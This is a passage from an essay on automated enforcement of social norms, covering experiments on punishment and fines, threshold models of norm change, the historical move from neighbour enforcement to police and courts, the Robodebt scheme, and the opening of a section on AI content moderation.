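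*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022) compared punishing and compensating as signals. Some bystanders could spend up to 45 cents to punish an unfair player, and others could spend up to the same amount to compensate the victim. An observer then chose between two bystanders who had spent different amounts. Observers chose the one who spent more on compensation 63 times out of 65, but the one who spent more on punishment only 36 times out of 56. Bystanders who gave the victim nothing turned out to be less trustworthy, but declining to punish was a much weaker sign of untrustworthiness. Many participants misunderstood some of the rules, though the main results held when those participants were excluded.

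Punishment is an ambiguous signal because it can come from spite as well as fairness. Onlookers seem to take this into account. In *Why we don't always punish*, Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019) found that punishing makes uninvolved third parties look more moral but doesn't improve the reputation of victims who punish.

If automated punishment removed only this signal, people would still have a better way to find trustworthy partners. But people who are punished also draw conclusions about the punisher's motives, and those conclusions can affect whether they cooperate.

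### Paying people to punish

*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) examines what happens when punishers gain from punishing. In the basic game, the first player has $20 and either keeps it all or gives half to a second player. A third player can take $5 or $10 away from the first, whether or not the first player shared. Some of these punishers received a bonus each time they took money away, and the first player knew about the bonus but not its size.

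In the opening experiment, with 950 first players, about 58% shared when there was no punisher, about 59% when the punisher was unpaid, and only about 49% when the punisher was paid. Unpaid punishment did not increase sharing in this single round, but paid punishment reduced it.

In a second experiment, which ran for 12 rounds, paid punishers took money from 72% of the players who kept everything and 23% of those who shared. Unpaid punishers took money from 51% and 8%, respectively. Keeping the money therefore raised a player's risk of punishment by 49 percentage points with a paid punisher and 43 points with an unpaid one. By that measure, players had slightly more reason to share when the punisher was paid. Yet they shared less, starting in their first round with a paid punisher, before they had any experience of one.

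Alam and Rai then removed unfair punishment. For eight rounds, a program took $10 from every player who kept the money and nothing from anyone who shared. The 994 players thought the program was a person. They ended each round with $10 whatever they did, so sharing cost them nothing. Sharing increased over the rounds, but players who believed their punisher was paid shared less than the others throughout.

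Cooperation recovered only when the researchers limited the punisher's power; eight rounds of perfect conduct by the punisher had not restored it. In a fourth experiment, with 1,011 players, some were told in advance that the punisher could act only against those who kept everything. This increased sharing under both kinds of punisher and almost eliminated the difference between them.

The second players, who benefit from sharing, did not foresee this. When 399 of them could choose their conditions, 42.5% picked a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Based on the first experiment, they could expect to earn $4.87 with a paid punisher and $5.84 with none. With the most popular kind of paid punisher, who could take $10, they could expect only $4.73. In a separate survey, 63% of people who had read the rules expected second players to earn more with a paid punisher.

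Alam and Rai offer two explanations. The first player may fear that a paid punisher will take their money even if they share, or may conclude from the payment that everyone in the game is out for themselves. One result supports the second explanation: 72% of people who imagined a game with a paid punisher thought the game's purpose was to maximise earnings, against 53% of those who imagined an unpaid punisher. The experiments do not show how much each explanation contributes. All the participants were Americans playing for small sums or a chance of larger ones.

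### Fines as prices

A fine can also change how people see the breach. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported the best-known case in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. Six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels for being at least ten minutes late, and added the fine to the monthly bill. Late collections roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

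One explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher, and the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something they could buy. On this reading, the fine replaced condemnation with a price, and removing the fine did not bring the condemnation back. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that depends less on morality. Parents may have worried about what the centre would do if they were often late, then learned from the small fine that it would do very little.

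Either could happen in the quiet carriage. A caller who knows the charge is £5 may decide the call is worth it and stop wondering what nearby passengers think. But people administered the small, predictable charge in the Haifa study, so its result is a warning about automatic fines in particular only because software makes such charges easy to impose.

### Experiments with machine punishers

Software loses nothing by punishing, so by the logic of costly signalling its sanctions cannot show a personal commitment to the rule. They can still show something about the people who installed the software. If those people keep the fines, as a railway or a platform might, Alam and Rai's results suggest that users will suspect their motives.

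The closest experimental test is more favourable to machines. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design of Jordan and colleagues with bots in some of the roles. One player, a person or a bot, could give up a quarter of its resources to make another player who had refused to share lose half. Observers then decided how much of their money to entrust to the first player. They entrusted 21 percentage points more to people who had punished than to people who had not, and the difference for bots was 19 points. With about 300 observers in each condition, the data are compatible with punishment increasing trust by up to 8 points more for people than for bots, or up to 5 points more for bots than for people.

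Sharing was again the stronger signal. It earned people 54 points of trust and bots 45, a statistically significant gap. The victim's identity also mattered, since people who punished someone for not sharing with a bot gained only 5 points.

The bots in this experiment nominally paid to punish. In a preliminary study, participants mostly disagreed that bots want money but agreed that bots behave as if they did. Observers may have inferred that someone had programmed the punishing bot to play fair, which would help them decide whether to send it money. They could have made that inference even if the bot had punished for free, but the experiment didn't include such a bot.

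*Outraged AI* (2025) tested language models as bystanders who could pay to punish, and reports that emotion influenced their decisions more than cost did. A developer could therefore build an enforcer that spends from a budget and expresses outrage. Whether this would impress onlookers depends on whether they believe that the machine, or someone behind it, loses something that matters.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied a case where a person does bear the loss. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so it punishes a stingy offer at the rejecting player's expense. The researchers asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate most people would find various rejections. Overall, the ratings did not differ significantly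 between rejections by a person and rejections by a language model on that person's behalf.

Other researchers have argued that a machine's rejection has no social meaning because people see machines as tools with no standing to punish. Niszczota and Antoniou's result is evidence against the idea that people find enforcement by machines improper, but it does not show whether a proposer would feel condemned by the machine's rejection or make a fairer offer next time.

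In Locci and Massoni's *Judged by Robots* (2025), four players contributed to a common project, and anyone who gave less than the maximum chose whether a computer or a fifth participant would punish them. One treatment had two scales of penalties. For example, a player who had contributed half could lose either 95 or 150 points. The computer picked a scale at random, while the fifth participant could decide which to use. Players who had broken the rule badly tended to prefer the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be.

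Players rated the fairness of computer and human punishments similarly, except that they thought the milder penalty fairer when a person had chosen it. A likely reason is that leniency is a kindness only when someone could have chosen to be harsh, and the computer's penalty was drawn at random. These ratings come from a game with fixed penalties, but Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging in decisions such as sentencing and bail.

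Punishment by a machine may deter people more than punishment by a human. In *Perceptions of Justice*, Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi asked people about identical punishments from an AI system and a human judge. Participants expected the AI's punishments to deter more, but the difference was significant for leaving dog waste on the street and not for lighting fires in dry areas. The study did not measure whether the punishments actually deterred anyone.

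### What a free punisher could gain and lose

Software can apply a penalty every time, has no anger to act on, and can be restricted in ways that a human punisher is not. In Alam and Rai's fourth experiment, cooperation recovered because players knew that the punisher could not punish anyone who shared. A program can enforce that restriction when the breach is as easy to identify as keeping $20, but few norms are so clear-cut. A noise sensor that sometimes fines people for coughing can't guarantee that it will punish only those who break the rule, and passengers who know this may distrust it even if it rarely makes that mistake.

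Automation also protects enforcers from revenge. Nikos Nikiforakis showed in 2008 that players in a public goods game punish less when those they punish can retaliate, and that cooperation then breaks down. Passengers face no such retaliation when a billing system issues the fine.

How automation affects condemnation depends more on the software's design. Software can state the norm along with the penalty, the combination that was effective in the experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues. Language models can also discuss the norm. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with their partners before each decision, and they cooperated with language models that acted fairly about as often as with other people. That experiment did not involve automated sanctions, so it shows only that people can reach a cooperative understanding with software they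 know is software. A notice telling the caller that eleven passengers had complained would do more than state or discuss the norm, because it would pass on disapproval that people actually felt.

Direct evidence on the central question is missing because none of these experiments compares a person who pays to punish, a person who punishes for free and a machine that punishes for free, with the same penalties for the same acts. They also don't show what happens to cooperation after a machine stops punishing. The Haifa parents' behaviour makes that especially important to test, since a fine that works while it lasts could still weaken the norm after it ends.

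## How breaking norms changes them, and what full enforcement would prevent

Short phone calls become acceptable in a train's quiet carriage once passengers stop reacting to them. Many informal norms change this way, because each breach that nobody objects to gives the next person less to fear. An enforcer that stopped every breach could prevent such changes, including the ones most people want.

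### Why the first few rule-breakers matter

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled choices in which the risk of acting depends on how many others act. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model fits any choice between two options, including whether to keep or break a norm.

In a hypothetical group of 100 regular passengers, each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must make calls before they will too. The passenger with threshold 0 calls whatever the others do. That one caller is enough for the passenger with threshold 1, those two are enough for the passenger with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 make calls.

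If a passenger with threshold 2 replaces the one with threshold 1, the first passenger still calls, but everyone else is waiting for at least two callers, so the calls stop at one. The two groups want almost the same things, yet only one group abandons the rule. Granovetter concluded that inferring people's preferences from what a crowd does is hazardous.

In general, if $r_t$ is the share of people who have joined in by time $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share whose threshold is $x$ or lower, then:

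$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

The process stops when everyone whose threshold has been reached is already taking part.

Enforcement can create the same kind of gap. If the operator stops the passengers with thresholds 0, 1 and 2, the passenger with threshold 3 never sees three people call. Nobody calls, although the other 97 would all have called if the first three had.

The cascade in this group is unusually fragile, because stopping any one passenger halts it. Suppose instead that two passengers have each threshold from 0 to 49. Enforcement that stops one of each pair leaves one passenger at each threshold, and all 50 of them end up calling. Patchy enforcement therefore lets this norm change, but enforcement that reliably stops both passengers with threshold 0 prevents any change.

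Automated enforcement also removes the protection that rule-breakers get from a crowd. In Granovetter's riot example, joining becomes less risky as the crowd grows, because each rioter is less likely to be caught. A sensor linked to a billing system can fine the hundredth passenger to make a call as easily as the first. Seeing others make calls may still embolden passengers who feared their neighbours' disapproval, but not those who feared the fine.

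Real people are less predictable than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person some chance of acting before their threshold was reached, or of failing to act afterwards. At one of the noise levels they used, a passenger with threshold 2 who sees one caller has a 45% chance of calling in the next round, so the stalled cascade would probably restart. They found that a little randomness made outcomes depend much less on any one missing person and could start a cascade without a determined instigator. Stopping a few known troublemakers may therefore only delay a change, while a system that stops everyone would also stop these accidental instigators.

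### How a committed quarter changed a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority must be to overturn an established practice. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

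In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the other players adopted it, and in most of these groups at least 72% did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough for the new name to spread.

The researchers explain this with a model in which players remember roughly their last 12 partners and choose the name that would have matched most of them. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, a player has about a 1.4% chance of meeting it in at least seven of 12 rounds. If a fifth does, the chance is 0.4%. Players who meet the new name that often switch to it, so their later partners meet it more often too. Below the critical size, these players switch back before enough others join them.

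The experiment involved a convention in Bicchieri's sense, because neither name was better and nobody gained by breaking with the group. The confederates' only penalty was the money both players lost when their names didn't match. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal and that emotional attachment to a real norm may create more resistance. They add that governments can plant committed minorities online, so a norm may change even if most people didn't want it to. The minority in the experiment could succeed only because other players saw the new name. If software had blocked the name before it reached a partner, even a much larger minority would have had no effect.

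### Opinions that people hide

Visible breaches matter most where people conceal what they think. Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore appear unshakeable and then lose its support after a slight rise in visible opposition, even if a trivial event caused that rise. The East European revolutions of 1989 surprised leaders, participants and observers.

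The same could happen to the unwanted veil in Bicchieri's example. If a few women stop wearing it and little happens to them, others who privately dislike it may see this and stop too.

Some evidence suggests that automated detection can stop such a process early. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines local unrest in China and police purchases of facial-recognition AI. Weather that makes protests more likely had a smaller effect on unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more of this technology. AI bought for purposes other than public security showed no such relationship, which suggests that police use was responsible. The study concerns political protest, and it doesn't show whether any norm or policy changed more slowly as a result.

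### Breaches that changed the law

In 1955, buses in Montgomery, Alabama, were segregated by law. Police arrested several Black women who refused to give up their seats, including Claudette Colvin in March and Rosa Parks in December. Parks's arrest set off a bus boycott that lasted more than a year. Colvin and three other women sued, and in November 1956 the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the segregation was unconstitutional.

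The authorities did not tolerate these breaches. The arrests helped the protesters by giving them a public cause and a legal grievance, so a system that detected and openly punished every breach might not have prevented this change. A bus that made it impossible for the women to sit down might have prevented it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) credits the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig with the point that people can't practise civil disobedience if technology makes the forbidden act impossible. Henry David Thoreau refused to pay a tax in protest, which he could not have done if his employer had deducted it automatically.

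Other changes depended on people breaking norms without being punished. Schneier on Security's *The Value of Breaking the Law* gives the example of Minnesota, which legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. Until 2001, the state's sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal. If the state had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s, few Minnesotans could have known a gay couple as neighbours or relatives. This is plausible but impossible to test, since Minnesotans could also have learned from other places.

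### The legal argument against perfect enforcement

Legal scholars have debated "perfect enforcement" since well before the current generation of AI. Mulligan (2008) argues in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, in a passage that Günther quotes, that perfect enforcement would make it harder for a society to build the momentum to change unjust or unwise laws.

*The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) compares legal change to evolution. Breaches and lenient decisions supply variation, and legislators and courts select from it. Most variations are useless or harmful, as most mutations are, but without any variation, legislators and courts may miss signs that a rule has become unfair. The analogy is imperfect because legislators can also invent a better rule before anyone breaks the old one. But a breach gives them a working example and shows that somebody cares enough to take a risk.

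In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) criticises two ideals that AI seems to make achievable: a law so precise that it tells each person exactly what to do in every situation, and compliance so complete that nobody deviates. He discusses an example from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, in which software gives a driver with twelve years' experience a personal speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a particular rainy afternoon.

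Günther fears that people who no longer have to decide whether to follow a rule will lose practice in judging rules, and so lose the ability to criticise them. His argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. He also objects that citizens with personal rules don't know which rules bind anyone else, so they cannot put themselves in each other's position. That would also disrupt a cascade, because a driver who sees another car doing 60 can't tell whether its driver is breaking a rule.

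Few of these critics oppose automation altogether. Günther thinks it would be hard to object to a car that a drunk driver cannot start, and treats personalised rules as a matter of degree. Thomas (2024) argues that even a state with unlimited resources and no obviously unjust laws has some duty not to enforce its own law, but that other considerations can override this duty.

### How discretion lets rules and opinion move separately

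Enforcement discretion is an enforcer's freedom to overlook a breach, treat it leniently or reinterpret it. Police, prosecutors, workplace supervisors and volunteer moderators of online communities all have it. It allows practice to change while the written rule stays the same.

A rule that lags behind public opinion may do little harm if enforcers stop applying it. Custers gives the example of blasphemy laws, which many Western countries no longer enforced in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of these countries have since repealed them, after prosecutors had shown that a country could manage without such a law.

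A rule can also be introduced before most people agree with it. Custers notes that laws partly describe how people behave and partly set a target for how they should. Suppose a town bans drivers from leaving their engines running outside schools, and its wardens spend the first year explaining the rule instead of issuing fines. Parents have time to get used to the rule, and the council can drop it if they never do. If fines were automatic from the first day, the council would have to either anger parents or delay the ban until most of them already agreed with it.

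### The case for enforcing every rule

Discretion also lets enforcers treat people unequally. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared police stops with speed-camera tickets in Chicago. According to NBC Chicago, on a street where half the drivers were Black and half were white, Black drivers would account for about 70% of police stops but 54% of camera tickets.

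The comparison is approximate because, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*, the researchers took the race of stopped drivers from police reports but inferred the race of drivers ticketed by cameras from the neighbourhood where each ticket was sent. The gap is still large, and it is hard to defend police discretion as a source of legal progress to a driver whom the police keep stopping.

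*Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* covers ten US cities and adjusts for how much people drove and sped. On average, police made more speeding stops in areas with more non-white residents, but the disparity varied by city. It was large in Mesa, Arizona, and reversed in Houston.

Leniency can also keep a bad law in force. In his 1869 inaugural address, US President Ulysses S. Grant said he knew of no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. If police ignore a foolish law when influential people break it, those people have no reason to campaign against it, whereas full enforcement would give them one.

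People can even protest a rule by obeying it. The law review article *Uncivil Obedience* describes a group of California motorists who challenged the 55-mile-per-hour freeway limit in 1993 by strictly obeying it. They caused serious disruption and enraged other drivers. A rule that works only because most people break it could therefore fail visibly under full enforcement.

Cascades also spread harmful behaviour. Granovetter's example was a riot, and littering or bribery, if tolerated, can spread from the first few offenders to everyone else. Stanford CIS asks whether a society that could switch off murder would decline to do so. Very few people would want to keep such an act possible in case opinion about it changed.

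Finally, software can change much faster than custom. In Casey and Niblett's proposal, a driver's personal speed limit changes as soon as conditions do. Families bound girls' feet for centuries, whereas a railway could change its noise threshold overnight, though the new threshold might not be better for passengers.

### What could replace tolerated breach

Tolerated breaches let people try an alternative, show onlookers how many others want it, and alert whoever can change the rule. Updating rules faster does not do any of this by itself. If the sensors deterred all phone calls, the railway's records would show a silent carriage whether or not passengers supported the rule.

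A vote would fill part of that gap. A secret ballot lets people reveal a hidden opinion without anyone having to go first, so it deals with Kuran's problem better than openly breaking the norm does. But somebody has to put the question to a vote, and voters may have to judge an arrangement they have never seen in practice. The people a rule hurts most may also have no vote. Custers observes that in apartheid South Africa the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules themselves.

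Custers prefers a system in which officers apply the rule by default but can depart from it if they give a reason, and software records each departure. In the quiet carriage, passengers near a caller could cancel the fine by pressing a button, and the railway could publish how often they did so. If they cancelled 80% of fines for calls under a minute, everyone would know that the norm had changed. The cancellation rate would be more informative than ordinary silence, which can mean either consent or fear of an argument.

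But an exception still needs someone's approval, and some changes begin with acts that hardly anyone would approve. Gay couples in Minnesota in the 1950s depended on the state not finding out, since they could not have expected officials to log an exception for them. To keep breaches like theirs possible, a society would have to leave some places unmonitored or some rules without automatic enforcement.

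An experiment could test these substitutes by adapting Centola and colleagues' naming game. The new name would pay more than the established one, giving players a reason to want the change. Some groups would have no fines. In others, software would automatically fine anyone who used the new name. A third set would have the same fines, but players could also either hold secret votes or cancel fines and see how often others had done so. If this third set adopted the new name as quickly as the groups without fines, the substitute would have worked, at least for a simple convention.

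Outside the laboratory, researchers could compare towns that automated enforcement of the same rule at different times. Anonymous surveys, starting before the automation, would show when most residents turned against the rule, and public records would show when the town changed it. A longer delay between the two in the automated towns would support Mulligan and Custers. The researchers would also need to track rules that residents wanted to keep, because a town that loosened every rule on request would have short delays too.

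## The earlier shift from neighbours to police, courts and offices

In sixteenth-century England, people relied largely on their neighbours to chase thieves, fine the owners of stray pigs and shame violent husbands. By 1900, salaried police, lawyers and clerks did much of that work. This shift is an imperfect precedent for AI enforcement, because the new enforcers were still people and the change took centuries. But the comparison still helps to separate the restraints that came from enforcers being neighbours from those that came from their being human.

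### Neighbours as enforcers in England

Anyone who witnessed a crime had a legal duty to try to catch the offender. When a constable raised a "hue and cry", everyone within earshot had to join the chase, according to The History of London's *Crime and policing in Georgian London*. Male householders took turns patrolling the streets at night. London Lives' *Policing* describes this duty as onerous and unpaid, and the watchmen carried only a staff.

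Manor courts, the local courts of landed estates, dealt with everyday nuisances. Waddell (2012), in *Governing England through the Manor Courts, 1550-1850*, examined records of about 450 sessions from more than 100 manors. In many communities, householders met regularly as jurors to write local rules, then watched whether their neighbours kept them. The people who judged a breach were therefore bound by the same rule.

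Church courts handled sexual misconduct and insults, and they too depended on what neighbours knew. The Many-Headed Monster's *Truth and Trust* (2024) describes defamation cases in which witnesses told the court whether someone had accused a neighbour of perjury and how much the accusation had damaged the neighbour's reputation.

Rough music was a way to shame somebody without a court. *The Forms of Rough Music* (Banks, 2014) describes crowds that banged pots and pans as they paraded through a community. According to Bunk's *Ye Olde Morality-Enforcement Brigades*, the targets included men who beat their wives, but also unwed mothers, men whose wives had been unfaithful, and old widows who married much younger men.

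### Merchants and the problem of strangers

In a small group, everyone hears about a cheat and stops trading with him. Merchants had a harder problem, because a trader who cheated someone at a distant fair might never return. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a private judge could make the same kind of boycott work among strangers.

The judge keeps a list of traders who owe damages. Before each deal, both traders pay a small fee to check the list, and neither will deal honestly with anyone on it. A trader who has paid the fee and is then cheated can complain to the judge, who can award damages but can't force anyone to pay.

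Suppose an honest deal earns each trader 10, while cheating an honest partner earns 20. Checking the list carries a fee of 1, and a victim can spend 5 on a complaint to win damages of 15. A trader who cheats and then pays the damages ends up 5 worse off than one who deals honestly. A cheat who refuses to pay saves 15 but loses all future deals, each worth 9 after the fee. If the trader values each deal at 90% of the one before, those future deals are worth 81 now, so the trader pays.

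The arrangement fails if people trade too rarely. A trader who values each future deal at half the one before it would pay no more than 9 to stay in business, but damages of 9 are too low to deter cheating that gains 10.

Milgrom and his co-authors based the model partly on the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from much of Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne had appointed fair-wardens by the 1170s, and by the 1260s these officials could confiscate goods and fine or imprison people.

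Edwards and Ogilvie also reject the economic historian Avner Greif's account of the fairs. In Greif's "community responsibility system", if a merchant defaulted and his home court did not compensate the creditor, the creditor's court seized property from any merchants of the defaulter's town. That gave the town a reason to judge its own members fairly, but it made merchants liable for other people's debts. Both theories show how merchants could have enforced contracts among themselves, but the fairs, the best-known example, seem to have relied on the state.

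### Why people handed the work over

In England, the growth of markets strained enforcement by neighbours. Muldrew (1996), in *The Culture of Reconciliation*, found that people first tried to settle disputes through neighbours, who saw reconciliation as a Christian duty. As trade became more complex, this became harder and more disputes went to court. Muldrew estimates that in the decades around 1600 people began about 400,000 lawsuits a year in town courts, over 500,000 in rural courts and 60,000 in the central and regional courts, which was more than one for every household in the country. Most arose from credit and contracts. Even after going to court, many people sought a settlement through arbitration.

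Householders also grew tired of enforcing rules themselves. Many Londoners paid deputies to take their turns on the night watch, and from 1735 parishes obtained Acts of Parliament that let them tax residents and hire watchmen instead. By 1800 the vast majority of the city's watchmen drew a salary. According to London Lives, many householders gave up the job willingly, well before the government created a police force. People may hand enforcement to software because they, too, are tired of doing it.

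The new Metropolitan Police put 3,000 uniformed constables on patrol between September 1829 and May 1830, according to *Detection and Prevention* (Emsley, 1986). Prosecution changed more slowly. Victims continued to identify and prosecute offenders until the late nineteenth century, according to Digital Panopticon, and England had no national prosecution service until 1986.

The sociologist Max Weber described the new kind of enforcer in *Economy and Society* (1922). His ideal official is a trained, salaried specialist who keeps files and applies general written rules to everyone alike. Weber compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine because he thought it was faster, more precise and more predictable than older forms of administration.

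The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that norms themselves changed in a similar way. People who knew each other well once shared a sense of whether an act was wrong, based on details that outsiders could not see. As strangers mixed more, people began to state norms in words and apply them to descriptions that a third party could check. Hanson thinks this removed many useful local details, although combining many local norms may also have averaged out some of their errors. He gives no measurements. If he is right, the change made norms easier to automate, since a rule that a distant clerk can apply from a file is much simpler to program than one that depends on knowing the people involved.

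### What people gained and lost

The shift to courts gave outsiders someone to appeal to. In 1631 the constable and the poor-relief overseer of Bale, a village in Norfolk, whipped a man named John Massingham as a vagrant and took him to the village where he was born. The county's justices of the peace, who acted for the Crown, found that he had long been an apprentice in Bale and had later worked there for another employer. Bale had pretended otherwise because it feared having to support him. Tenants who disagreed with their manor court could also turn to the justices' courts.

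Foreign merchants benefited too. In 1242–43, people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to Champagne. The count threatened to ban all Piacenza's merchants from his fairs unless the victims received compensation. Edwards and Ogilvie add that foreign merchants at the fairs could choose between princely and town courts, which gave both kinds of court a reason to judge fairly.

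Violence also declined, but mostly before the new police were introduced in 1829, so they explain little of the change. The historian Keith Wrightson's lecture *Crime and the Law* describes homicide as already falling gradually in early modern England. Manuel Eisner's 2003 survey of European records puts the English rate at about 20 killings a year per 100,000 people in the Middle Ages and under 2 in the eighteenth century. Courts may have helped by giving people an alternative to revenge. Emsley finds the new police's effect on crime extremely difficult to assess, and thinks traditional historians exaggerated it.

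The losses are harder to measure. History Today's *The Old English Constabulary* describes constables as village "headmen" who had mediated between their neighbours and the Crown. An officer from elsewhere would not know which quarrel lay behind a complaint. Muldrew finds that as lawsuits multiplied, people increasingly believed only the threat of legal authority could keep relations friendly. They still valued reconciliation, but more as a practical necessity than as the normal state of a community. He also warns against imagining that villages had ever been harmonious. Hanson thinks people have since lost the habit of correcting each other, to the point that it is now impolite to tell someone they are being rude.

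### Diamond dealers and online crowds

Some groups went on enforcing their own rules. In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Bernstein (1992) studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members could make a binding deal with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche". Members had to take disputes to arbitrators they elected from among themselves. Members filed roughly 150 cases a year and settled most of them before judgment.

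The club kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly. If he had not paid within ten working days, it displayed his picture in the clubrooms and informed diamond exchanges around the world. This resembles the list in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model. The arbitrators could also try to repair a reputation. When a dealer accused another of stealing a stone that the accuser had mislaid, they ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

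But the arbitrators did not explain their decisions, and many dealers thought they simply split the difference. State courts upheld the members' agreement to use arbitration but could overturn a decision reached through unfair procedures. One court sent a case to an independent arbitrator because a letter circulating in the mostly Jewish club had accused the plaintiff of sympathising with the Palestine Liberation Organization. So even this famous example of private enforcement relied on the state to protect an unpopular member.

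Arbitration among diamond dealers also depended on trust, but Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* reports that dealers have since lost trust in each other and confidence in the arbitration. His *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes how cheaper labour in India displaced Western merchants and how the mining company De Beers began selling directly to consumers.

Public shaming has returned on a much larger scale. In 2025 a camera at a Coldplay concert showed the head of a technology company embracing its head of human resources. Internet users concluded that they were having an affair, tens of millions of people watched the clip, and both resigned. An essay in Persuasion argues that cities had freed people from the surveillance of village life, and that social media has brought that surveillance back without the help that villagers gave each other. Punishment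 is also far more random, because most people who break the same norm go unnoticed while a few face a worldwide audience.

People who made rough music had to keep living beside their target, while online crowds do not. Hanson adds that people use shared outrage to show which group they belong to, so they may care more about looking righteous than about punishing fairly. Online, people still do the condemning, but recommendation software partly determines whom they see.

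### The links that kept officials responsive

Police and clerks could have become indifferent to the people they governed. Several links made that harder, and automation affects each of them differently.

Officials came from the population they policed. Manor courts chose village constables, who had to live with the neighbours they arrested. In one seventeenth-century verse, constables complain that the justices will punish them if they neglect their duty and that "the townsmen will storm" if they do it. This link between officials and their neighbours could also serve a village's selfishness, as John Massingham discovered. An automated enforcer removes the link because it has no neighbours. The people who design and run it do, but these people are fewer and may live far from anyone they penalise.

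Officials could also refuse an order or go easy on someone. London Lives reports that most constables acted only when a victim complained or a justice issued a warrant, partly because they lived in the neighbourhood and feared violence or lawsuits. Automation removes this freedom unless somebody can override the software. A language model can refuse an instruction, and researchers have compared how often people and models refuse dishonest ones. However, a developer can retrain a model that refuses too often.

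Australia's "Robodebt" scheme demanded welfare repayments without a human check. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to look for people who had claimed too much. It took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and often assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Someone who earned $13,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned $500 in every fortnight they were unemployed. People who received a demand had to prove that they owed nothing. Some staff saw the errors and complained, but the system could send demands without their agreement.

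Enforcement once needed witnesses, who could stay silent if they thought a punishment too harsh. In 1830, bankers from more than 200 towns asked Parliament to abolish the death penalty for forgery. They were often the victims of forgers, but the threat of hanging made people unwilling to prosecute or convict. Parliament abolished the penalty for most forgeries two years later. Cameras and transaction records remove the need for witnesses because they supply the evidence. Software that acts on users' complaints still depends partly on people's willingness to report.

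Governments also depend on willing compliance. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that most people pay their taxes without direct force if they believe that others are paying and that the government is keeping its side of the bargain. Since checking everyone would be too expensive, rulers have a reason to maintain those beliefs. Automation weakens this reason by making checks cheap, but does not remove it, because people can still attack the equipment. When London extended a charge on polluting vehicles to its outer suburbs in 2023, opponents damaged or stole hundreds of the cameras that enforced it.

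AI could weaken this link further by changing where states get their revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares a future state that taxes mainly AI companies to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

Juries gave ordinary people a direct say in punishment. In the eighteenth century, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39. Local juries also supervised officials. In 1567 the jurors of Sedgeford in Norfolk reported their constables for failing to inspect the villagers' bows and arrows. Automation weakens the public's say, because most automatic penalties are too small to reach a jury and most people pay without contesting them. Judges can still intervene. The Australian government conceded in court in 2019 that a Robodebt demand based on averaged income was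 unlawful, but by then the scheme had run for four years.

Automation weakens elections less than other checks on enforcers, at least where the enforcer is a public body. In 2010, voters in Houston, Texas, rejected the cameras used to fine drivers for running red lights, and the city eventually removed them. Private companies don't have to give the people they penalise a vote. Facebook let its users vote on policy changes from 2009 to 2012, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. The final vote was on whether to end this system, and most of the roughly 670,000 participants wanted to keep it. Facebook had about a billion users by then, so the result was not binding, and the company ended the system.

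## How automated content moderation works and how well it matches human judgment

Companies write most of the rules that decide what people can post on social media. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions by online platforms in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms rather than acting on reports of illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Software now makes many of these decisions, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is replacing much of its remaining human review with language models. Meta's tests, in which Meta itself decides what counts as a mistake, suggest that the models make fewer mistakes than people do.

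### One post's route through the system

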